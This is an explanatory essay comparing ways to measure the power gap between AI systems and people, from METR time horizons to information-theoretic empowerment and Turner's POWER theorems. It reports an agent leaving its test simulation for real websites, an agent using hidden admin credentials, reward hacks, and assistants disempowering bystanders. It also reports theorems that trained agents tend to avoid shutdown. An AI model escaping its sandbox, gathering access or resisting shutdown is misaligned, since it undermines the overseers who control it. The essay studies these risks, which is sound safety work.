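# Measuring the power gap between AI systems and humans with capability-set metrics

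## What a power gap is and what a measure of it must do

A power gap is the difference between the power of an AI system and the power of a person it affects. Many researchers expect AI systems to outstrip people, and some fear the result. The gap could be measured by test scores, income, the share of decisions that machines make, or the number of outcomes an agent can bring about, and these quantities can move in different directions. Proposed measures come from information theory, formal work on whether AI systems would seek power, the economist Amartya Sen's writing on freedom, and the indices development agencies use to count the poor. How large the gap looks, and perhaps whether it seems to be growing at all, depends on the measure chosen.

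### AI performance and power

The AI figures that newspapers report mostly measure performance, meaning what a system can do on tests. A prominent one is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. The horizon is the working time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its list in August 2025, it was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant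 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the skills models bring to AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

A horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage. METR warns against reading it as the time a system can act on its own, or as evidence that it could take over every job of that length. The tasks are tidy, with clear success criteria, and models look weaker on messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The scale is also uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving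 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps.

A model that passed every such test would still have no power if it ran on a sealed machine whose output nobody read. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, compares two copies of one model. One copy sits in an isolated test environment, while the other talks to users, runs tools or informs important decisions, so they pose different risks. Even a text-only channel gives a model some influence if people act on its advice.

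*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, breaks access down further. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities available in a system's environment, such as a working email account or the credentials to rent computers from a cloud provider. *Permissions* are the actions its developers authorise it to take. A system that can reach a social media site but has no permission to post can only read, and permission to post is useless if the system can't reach the site.

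An AI system's power depends on its situation, so the same software can have a great deal of power in one office and none in another. Performance still matters because it can help a system gain access. Apollo Research considers it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade people to grant them further affordances and permissions. People's power depends on their circumstances too. Sen uses *capability* to mean a person's real opportunity to do or be something, which money or a legal right provides only under suitable conditions.

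### Power to and power over

Philosophers distinguish "power to" from "power over". Power to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power over is the ability to get someone else to do what they would not otherwise have done, a definition that goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses this distinction to show that AI systems gaining power does not by itself mean that people will lose it. One party's gain does require another's loss in the case of domination, Bales's term for illegitimate power over someone, because domination needs a victim. But AI systems would primarily have reason to seek power to, which one party can gain without another losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and the cured patients can also do more.

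Having power over people does not always take something away from them. Bales uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

A gain in "power to" can still harm others. Easily acquired land, minerals and money are limited, and a system that collects them may leave less for people. It may also use them to control people, or reshape the world in ways that are bad for them. Whether any of this happens is an empirical question, and the gap alone cannot show whether people have lost power. If an AI's "power to" doubles while a person's rises by a tenth, the gap has widened, but the person has so far lost nothing in absolute terms. A useful measure therefore has to give a level for each side as well as the difference between them.

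In Bales's account, individuals can lose the power to build good lives for themselves, and humanity can lose its influence over where civilisation goes. The second loss could happen while daily life stayed comfortable, so adding up everyone's private options might not reveal it.

### States, goals and bits

The formal measures use the same few terms. An *agent* is anything that acts, whether a person or an AI system. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses. In each state the agent can take certain *actions*, and the model gives the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

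A model can represent what an agent wants as a reward function or as a goal. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to collect as much as possible over time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses the simpler *goal*, which is the set of states in which the person's wish has come true. For example, the goal of being home by six is the set of all states in which the person is at home and it is not yet six. Assigning 1 to the states in the set and 0 to the rest turns a goal into a reward function. Converting a reward function into a goal loses detail, because a reward function can rank a good evening above a tolerable one, whereas a set can only include or exclude each state.

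Several measures are in bits. A *bit* is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the number that remain. In general, identifying one of *k* such possibilities takes log₂ *k* bits. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that learning one thing provides, on average, about another. Suppose a lamp's switch is on half the time. If the wiring is sound, seeing the lamp gives one bit about the switch. If the wire is cut, the lamp gives none, and if the connection is loose, it gives an amount in between.

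A small example shows where measures disagree. Exactly one of four outcomes, A, B, C or D, will occur. A person has two buttons and can produce only A or B. An AI system has four buttons, one for each outcome. Each chooses once while the other does nothing, and the chosen outcome is certain to occur.

Almost anyone would agree that the AI has more power here, but how much more is less obvious. The answer could be twice as much, two more outcomes, or some number of bits. It is also debatable whether C and D should count if nobody would ever want them.

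Two variants make the person's position worse. In the first, the buttons fail one time in five, so the person presses the button for A and gets B, or the reverse. In the second, the buttons work but the person errs one time in five, pressing the button for B when they want A, or the reverse. In both variants, someone who wants A gets it four times out of five. Comparing wishes with outcomes therefore can't distinguish the two, but comparing button presses with outcomes can, because it reveals a fault only in the first. The first variant calls for better buttons, and the second for clearer labels or more rest. Anyone designing a measure of power has to decide, knowingly or not, whether a person who errs lacks power or has it and uses it badly.

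### Why measure it

One reason to measure the power gap is that AI systems might gather power for themselves. Bales sets out the argument for this without endorsing all of it. It begins with AI systems becoming better than people at more and more tasks, growing numerous, and taking up positions in the economy and the armed forces. Some of them choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Money and general-purpose technology help with almost any goal, and having more of them usually helps more, so these systems have a reason to keep acquiring them. Nobody has a reliable way to ensure that a system's goals include respect for human wellbeing. Each step is open to doubt. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, in part because people will act to reduce the risk, and notes that a system with a use for human labour might do better to trade for it than to use force.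 To settle these doubts for any particular system, people need some agreement on what would count as gathering power.

The other reason does not depend on an AI that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems need people. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century, most governments rely largely on taxes from their citizens, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI takes over the work, that need disappears, along with much of the incentive to keep people satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The problem also spreads from the economy to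 politics and culture, because firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on shaping law and public opinion.

They distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but have less influence over economic and political decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though economic statistics still show a rich economy. Gross domestic product could rise in both cases, so it is a poor indicator of disempowerment.

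Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this story only makes things worse. In that story, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in earlier technological upheavals people argued over what was happening, organised and pushed back. The objection weakens any claim that the slide is the natural course of events. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that competition displaces whoever holds out, but how that pressure compares with political resistance is an open empirical question. Resistance also depends on people noticing that they are losing control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority, and calls for a formal framework that would define gradual disempowerment clearly.

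### Tests for a measure

Above all, a measure of people's power should fall when they lose real options, whatever happens to their income or formal rights. If the person in the four-outcome example loses the button for B, the number should drop, even if they are well paid for the loss. Formal access is a weak guide to real options. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of who can redirect AI, describes a training programme open to workers who have neither the time to attend nor the bargaining power to use what they learn. A measure that counts enrolment rights would rise, even though the workers' real options had changed little.

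The measure should also apply to both AI systems and humans. METR's time horizon places AI systems on a scale of human working time, but it doesn't measure the power of the person whose job is at stake. Labour's share of output covers humans but not AI, which is why Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share as a separate category. Even with a figure for each side, we can calculate a gap only if the two share a unit. Bales avoids calling power "zero-sum" for much the same reason, since saying that gains and losses cancel would require a common measure of both.

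A measure of the power gap must also be possible to estimate. The four-outcome example is easy because it comes with a complete list of outcomes and probabilities, which no city or labour market has. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they worry about have no external reference point for judging how well the system serves people. Estimating even a narrow measure such as the time horizon takes over a hundred tasks, paid professionals to set the baseline, about a thousand runs per model, and at least a week or two of work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, is limited to one form of disempowerment, which the researchers considered tractable.

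Finally, the measure should be hard to game. METR already has to check its runs for reward hacks, in which a model gets the score without doing the task as intended, and human reviewers examine the suspicious runs. Social indicators can be gamed too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still follow the law, but a government could pass short, readable statutes that hand every decision to software nobody understands. The risk grows if an AI system has the measure as its objective, as Heitzig and Potham propose for a measure of human power. Such a system could try to raise the score by splitting outcome A into "A on Monday" and "A on Tuesday", which would give the person one more option on paper but almost no real benefit.

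## Power as influence over future states

Empowerment measures an agent's power by how much its actions can change what it later observes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to study how organisms and robots might behave without an assigned task. Its main attraction is that computing it requires only the agent's possible actions, its possible observations, and the probabilities that connect them. Researchers don't have to specify what the agent wants, how strongly it wants it, or which outcomes matter.

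### The case for leaving goals out

Most people like situations that keep their options open. They would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open, an example Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use in *Empowerment* to argue that people value being prepared. They would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison, and they hold these preferences without working through every life they might lead.

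Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, extend this idea to other creatures. The sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account are seemingly unrelated kinds of success, each of which roughly tracks how much the creature can do next. Natural selection gives an animal very little feedback during its life, and one wrong move can kill it. An animal would therefore benefit from a general signal of how much room for action a situation leaves, even in situations it has never met before.

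Experiments with machines give this some support. A controller designed to reach states of high empowerment will balance a pendulum or steady a bicycle, even though it was not given the goal of staying upright. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, review these results, along with a study in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration.

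The argument is especially strong for measuring the power gap, because developers cannot reliably tell what an AI system wants and people disagree about what matters in a human life. A measure that doesn't depend on either could treat AI systems and humans alike. In earlier work with Glackin, Salge and Polani made the general claim that the formula keeps its structure for any agent whose interactions with the world can be described by probabilities, even if the agent's body changes completely.

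### Channel capacity

In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a channel takes a signal in at one end and delivers one at the other, possibly with noise. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's surroundings as a channel. The input is the agent's action *A*, and the output is what its sensors register afterwards, *S′*. The world determines how likely each *S′* is after each *A*. Empowerment in state *s* is the capacity of this channel:

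*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*), where the maximum is over all *p*(*a*).

Here *I* is mutual information and *p*(*a*) is the probability distribution over the agent's actions. How the world responds to each action stays fixed while *p*(*a*) varies. To look further ahead, we let *A* stand for a sequence of *n* actions. In the standard version, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and does not change it in response to what happens along the way.

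The agent doesn't have to follow the best *p*(*a*). Salge and Polani imagine an agent at the edge of a cliff. The added option of jumping raises its empowerment, even though it never has to jump.

Mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties:

*I*(*A*; *S′*) = *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*).

The first term, the entropy of the outcome, is the number of bits an observer is missing before learning which action the agent took. The second is the number still missing afterwards. In a deterministic world each action has one certain result, so the second term is zero. Entropy is highest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by spreading its choices evenly over the *N* states within reach. Empowerment is then simply

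*E* = log₂ *N*.

Klyubin's group first illustrated this with an agent in a maze that can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. In the open, the agent can reach five squares in one move, or about 2.3 bits. At the end of a blind alley it can only stay or turn back, which is 1 bit. Looking ten moves ahead means considering nearly ten million sequences of actions, many of which end on the same square and add nothing. If the outcomes are uncertain, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best *p*(*a*), but it soon becomes too slow as the number of actions and states grows. Much of the later research on the measure responds to this difficulty.

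### The four-outcome example in bits

In the four-outcome example, the person can bring about two outcomes and the AI four. The person's empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and the AI's is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, so the power gap is 1 bit. A one-bit gap always means that one side can reach twice as many outcomes as the other, so an AI with 2,000 reachable outcomes would also be one bit ahead of a person with 1,000. If the person loses the button for B, they can bring about only one outcome and their empowerment drops to zero, as it should when someone has no choice left.

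Empowerment is lower when the buttons fail one time in five. If the person presses both buttons equally often, A and B remain equally likely, so *H*(*S′*) is still 1 bit. But someone who knows which button the person pressed now faces an 80–20 uncertainty about the result, which is about 0.72 bits. Empowerment is therefore about 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, because no other mix of presses gives a higher figure.

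That is a large reduction for a person who still gets what they want four times out of five. It is so large because capacity measures how much information the person could send reliably over many presses. With a suitable code, they could use the faulty buttons to send about 28 reliable yes-or-no answers per hundred presses, but this is of little use to someone who will press once and wants A. Oddly, empowerment can also rise as the fault gets worse. If the buttons deliver the wrong outcome half the time, it makes no difference which one the person presses, and empowerment is zero. Empowerment returns to 1 bit if they deliver the wrong outcome every time, because a person who knew about the swap could press the other button.

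If the buttons work but the person errs one time in five, their empowerment is still 1 bit. The formula takes the maximum over every way of pressing the buttons, so the way this person presses them doesn't affect the result. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the best *p*(*a*) is used only to score the state, not to predict what the human will do. Klyubin and colleagues intended the measure to ignore the agent's actual behavior, and they compare this to taking out the agent's controller and studying the empty shell.

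The result is defensible, because a person who presses the wrong button by mistake still has working buttons. But it is awkward for measuring the power gap, because an AI system that confused people into pressing the wrong button would not reduce their empowerment.

The same holds for AI systems. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the connection between an agent's body and its environment, which a given controller may use only in part. Two language models with the same tools and permissions would have equal empowerment even if one were far more skilled than the other. Channel capacity therefore measures an AI system's access to the world but not its performance.

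### What the modeller still has to choose

Even a measure that leaves out goals requires some judgment about what matters, because someone has to decide what the agent's sensors register. Salge and Polani acknowledge how much depends on this choice. For a robot that senses only its own position, empowerment measures mobility. If it also has a camera, places with varied views score higher. When a robot protects a human's empowerment, the sensors that its designers attribute to the human determine which of the human's abilities it protects.

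Empowerment can also be gamed through the choice of sensors. If they record the day as well as the outcome, splitting A into a Monday and a Tuesday version raises the person's empowerment from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a board of useless switches to prove that extreme padding of this kind can produce high empowerment even when the person can't achieve any goal they might have.

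The modeller also chooses how far ahead to look, and Alexander Turner, who proposed a rival measure, has objected that empowerment depends on this choice. Salge and Polani give a practical reason to worry about it. Environmental laws restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, so over a short horizon such a law looks like a pure loss of empowerment. A robot that looked only a few steps ahead might stop a bullet, but it would miss the law's later benefits.

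Empowerment is also harder to define when several agents act at once. In the example, each party chooses while the other does nothing. If both pressed buttons at once, the effect of the person's buttons would depend on what the AI did. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several agents that interact. For one robot and one human, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fix the robot's policy and treat it as part of the human's environment. They also let the human react to events along the way. This gives the human a definite empowerment value, but the value depends on the robot's policy.

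### Assistants that try to empower people

If empowerment is good to have, an assistant could aim to increase someone else's. It would then not have to guess what the person wants, which assistants often get wrong.

Salge and Polani worked out an early version for robots, still defining empowerment as channel capacity. They distinguish the robot's empowerment, the human's empowerment, and transfer empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. They propose these as rough substitutes for Asimov's laws that a robot should preserve itself, protect humans and obey them. In one simulation, a laser beam that cannot hurt the robot bars a human's path. A robot that maximises the human's empowerment blocks the beam, but only when the human is near enough to walk through the gap. It also avoids standing right beside the human, where it would be in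 the way. The simulations were proofs of principle in simple spaces, and Salge and Polani do not present the three quantities as a complete ethics for robots.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on real people, after a first experiment in simulation. There, blocks trapped a simulated human on a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. The researchers estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. This matches channel capacity only when actions have deterministic results and the sample includes every reachable end state.

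When the human was trapped in the centre of the grid, the empowerment assistant freed them to reach their goal in every trial. An assistant that tried to infer the goal succeeded in only half the trials when it considered every square a candidate, because it sometimes put a block on the square the human wanted. When it had just two candidates, one of them correct, it succeeded in every trial and took about half as many steps as the empowerment assistant (2.57 on average against 4.8).

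For the human experiment, Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. Counting end states makes little sense when positions are continuous, so they simulated ten random flights from each state and measured the variance of the final positions. They added this variance to the reward of an AI copilot. Twenty people played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with an otherwise identical one without the bonus. The success rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it. Players also rated their control of the craft higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

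Variance is a rough proxy for control, because random wind could scatter a craft's end positions widely while leaving its pilot powerless. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes equal noise in every state. They also found that too large a bonus made the copilot override the player and hover, sometimes preventing a landing. Hovering keeps every position within reach but doesn't help a player who wants to land.

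Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped the maximum from the formula. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the person's actual behaviour. A computer can estimate it from recordings without finding the best possible *p*(*a*). Assistants trained this way did better than earlier methods on obstacle grids and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A 2025 follow-up by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, *Training LLM agents to empower humans*, extends the approach to language models.

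The four-outcome example shows that using actual behaviour does not solve the problem of the person who errs. Take a person with two reliable buttons who always wants A. If they never slip, they press the same button every time, so their presses carry no information and their effective empowerment is zero. If they slip one time in five, it rises to about 0.72 bits. Slips raise the score because it measures variation in what people do, and someone with a settled purpose varies little.

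Myers and colleagues average over people, or occasions, with different goals, and prove that for a sufficiently long horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the reward people can expect on average. The proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that people choose better actions more often. The guarantee therefore depends on how goals are distributed across people, although the assistant doesn't need to know any individual's goal.

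### Estimates for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applied effective empowerment to AI systems that browse websites and use software tools. Counting states doesn't work well with text, because different wordings, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", can describe the same state. Their method, EELMA, therefore turns each observation and action into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then trains one network to judge which later observation fits the current one, and another to do the same when also given the agent's action. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action affected later observations.

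Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on small grids and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could calculate the true values directly. EELMA's estimates agreed well with these values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting cut the agents' effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and their performance fell too. Effective empowerment thus depends on skill, which channel capacity leaves out. On harder versions of both tasks, the agents' effective empowerment also fell further below capacity, so the difference gives some idea of how much of its access an agent can exploit.

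On realistic tasks the results were more mixed. Song and colleagues ran four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four areas, models with higher empowerment also earned higher rewards (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). The shopping site showed no such relation, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Pooled over all four areas, the correlation was only 0.39. On the airline queries in a customer-service benchmark, three sizes of the Qwen model had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, in the same order as their success. On the retail queries, the order reversed. All three models failed nearly every task, and the smaller ones made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages.

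A Qwen model scored high on empowerment but did badly on a simulated copy of Reddit. In 40% of its runs, it had left the simulation for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call the high score artificially inflated, which is reasonable if empowerment is supposed to predict success at the task. The score seems more accurate as a measure of power, because an agent that has left its test environment can affect more of the world, and a success rate doesn't measure that.

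In their last experiment, they hid a username and password on a website and gave agents tasks that required logging in as an administrator. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (The negative value is an approximation error, since true mutual information cannot be negative.) Nobody had labelled logging in as important, so a monitor for AI systems that gather power might use jumps in empowerment to flag when an agent gains access.

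The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may behave differently. A more basic limit, which Song and colleagues point out, is that these estimates do not capture an agent's indirect influence on what other agents believe and decide. This influence may be most of a chatbot's power.

### When helping one person costs another

Giving one agent more control can take control from another. When two agents share one thing to control, full control for one leaves none for the other. Salge and Polani noticed this tradeoff in a simulation where a robot shut down whenever a human came close. The human gained influence over the robot's position in exactly the zone where the robot lost it.

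Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what this means for people whom an assistant is not trying to help. They generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. One group of assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to help with the user's inferred goal. Neither group had any instruction about the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

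| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal and then standing on the goal. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing it did nothing for the user. Assistants that served an inferred goal learned to freeze the bystander whenever the user was near. The empowerment assistants froze the bystander less. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because these assistants already assumed a randomly moving bystander when they calculated the user's empowerment, so they had less to gain from freezing it.

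The program again uses a shortcut to compute the score. For each first move an agent could make, it simulates that move followed by two random ones and records where the agent ends up. The score is the mutual information between the first move and the final square, with all first moves equally likely, so it is neither channel capacity nor the effective empowerment of the agent's real behaviour. Everyone else, including the assistant, also moves at random in these simulations, so the score does not capture how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move, though it does reflect obstacles the assistant has already put in place.

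The percentages from this test suite shouldn't be read as rates for real assistants. Yang and colleagues built the layouts so that the user starts where boxes can trap them, and the figures count how often bystanders lost influence but not how much they lost. In a separate set of 110 layouts, the empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. The experiment does show that an assistant can raise one person's empowerment and lower another's without any hostile aim, and that changing the assistant's objective can make a large difference on identical layouts.

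An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues tried on the 106 layouts. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached their goals less often. The sum weighted both people equally, and Yang and colleagues know of no ground truth about whom an assistant should favour.

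## Power as expected success across many goals

Empowerment measures what an agent can bring about, whether or not anyone would want it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) take goals into account without assuming a particular one. They draw on the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. On this view, a person who is tied up has little power because the ropes get in the way of most goals. Their measure, POWER, is roughly how well an agent could expect to do if it were given a random goal and then pursued it perfectly.

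### The formula

For an agent in state *s*,

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R* is a reward function, and *R*(*s*) is the reward it gives for the present state, *s*. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. *V*\*(*s*) is the largest discounted total that any policy can collect from *s* onwards, including the reward for *s* itself. E is the average over many reward functions, weighted by probabilities the modeller chooses.

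The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) so that the agent gets no credit for the reward of its current state, which it cannot change. The fraction in front rescales the total. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every future step collects γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings this back to 1. The result is a weighted average of future reward per step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

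### The four-outcome example again

Suppose that outcomes are permanent and that each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Then γ cancels out, and POWER is the average reward of the best outcome the agent can reach. The highest of *k* such draws averages *k*/(*k* + 1). The person, with two outcomes, has a POWER of 2/3, and the AI, with four, has 4/5, so the gap is about 0.13. Economists calculate the value of flexibility in much the same way.

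If the person loses the button for B, their POWER falls to 1/2, whereas their empowerment fell to zero. Someone with no choice still gets an average outcome, so dividing the two scores would misleadingly suggest that the AI has only 1.2 times the person's power.

The scale also flattens near the top. An AI with 2,000 reachable outcomes is one bit ahead of a person with 1,000, but its lead in POWER is only about 0.0005. That small lead is reasonable for someone choosing once among a thousand unrelated outcomes, since another thousand would hardly improve their prospects. But it makes POWER less useful for noticing when an AI system's options multiply.

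When the buttons fail one time in five, the person presses the button for the outcome they prefer and gets it 80% of the time. The better of two outcomes averages 2/3 and the worse 1/3, so their POWER is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. They keep 60% of the advantage that two working buttons gave them over having no choice, but only 28% of their empowerment. The 60% figure seems fairer for a single press.

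Splitting A into a Monday and a Tuesday version raises the person's POWER from 2/3 to 3/4 if each version gets its own reward. The modeller can prevent this by giving both versions the same reward, to reflect that nobody cares about the day. With empowerment, the modeller can prevent it only by stopping the sensors from registering the day.

### Options the agent doesn't know how to use

The person who has working buttons but errs one time in five still has a POWER of 2/3, because *V*\* is the value of the best possible policy. Oddly, this definition also implies that you have the power to win the lottery, since there is a policy under which you buy the winning ticket.

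Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal rather than the best possible one. They illustrate it with an agent that has an astronomical number of possible actions. If the agent goes left, it can easily reach either of two outcomes. If it goes right, it can reach three, but two of them each require a particular action that it would never find by trial and error. With uniform rewards, the right side has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But the agent can find only one outcome there, so its score on the right is 1/2 under the second version, and it is better off going left.

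The person who errs scores 0.6 under this second version, the same as the person whose buttons fail. A person's score would therefore fall if an AI system confused them into pressing the wrong button. But the measure no longer distinguishes faulty buttons from faulty choices, and the modeller must know what the person would do under every goal they might have. The original version needs only a description of the world and a distribution of rewards.

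### Horizons and delayed choices

Turner and colleagues' first of two objections to empowerment is that its horizon is arbitrary. In one of their examples, an agent's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value. POWER, however, always settles on a value as γ approaches 1.

The second objection concerns sequences of choices. Suppose a traveller takes the coast road or the inland road to one of two towns. In one country, the coast road leads only to the northern town and the inland road only to the southern one. In another country, both roads lead to both towns. In either country, the traveller can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so their empowerment is 1 bit at each horizon. But a traveller who likes the coast and needs to be in the south can take the coast road there only in the second country. If the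 road and the town matter equally, the traveller's average reward is about 0.62 in the first country and 0.67 in the second.

Turner and colleagues mention an easy answer to the second objection, which is to measure the information that actions carry into the whole journey, not only into its endpoint. The first country would then score 1 bit and the second 2 bits. The first objection is strongest for an artificial agent with a known discount rate. Nobody knows a person's discount rate precisely, so for people the modeller has to choose γ, much as they would have to choose a horizon. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Turner (2022) says only that POWER "seems better" than empowerment.

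### Why more options usually mean more POWER

POWER depends heavily on which rewards the modeller considers likely. If A is certain to be the only outcome worth anything, the person and the AI both have a POWER of 1, so there is no gap. If C is certain to be the only one, the person has a POWER of 0 and the AI has 1. A modeller could give a shut-down agent the maximum score by assigning all the reward to being shut down.

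Turner and colleagues' main theorem limits this dependence by a symmetry argument. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a small example based on the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose death, the cherry and the apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. For each order that favours death, swapping death's value with that of either fruit gives an order that favours living.

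The general theorem replaces single outcomes with everything the agent could do over time. If the possibilities open from state A include a relabelled copy of those open from state B, then for any starting distribution of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states give A more POWER as give B more. A related theorem covers agents that maximize their long-run average reward. Under most ways of assigning rewards, such an agent does best by avoiding shutdown, because a shut-down agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent usually has several places where it could end up.

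Optimal agents do not necessarily seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a place with three possible destinations and another leads to a place with only two of the same three. The first place has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is best for only a third of reward functions, because for the other two thirds it is a longer route to the best destination.

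### From ideal agents to trained ones

Trained systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that a weaker property, *retargetability*, is enough. A way of making decisions is retargetable from death to fruit if, whenever its settings lead it to choose death, a swap in the settings makes it choose fruit instead. A program that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 is retargetable, but one that always chooses death is not. If *n* different swaps work and no two produce the same settings, at least *n* times as many settings lead to fruit as to death. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because people can aim a useful method at many tasks.

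But training doesn't choose goals at random, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit an agent's behaviour during training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which, in training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

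Such an agent may face an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Its training provides no evidence of how it values states it has never visited, so swapping the rewards of two such states produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit indefinitely makes it prefer to carry on, because in this model it receives the shutdown reward only once and the other reward repeatedly. With *n* such states, at least *n* fitting goals avoid shutdown for each one that favours it. With nine states, at least 90% of these goals would avoid shutdown.

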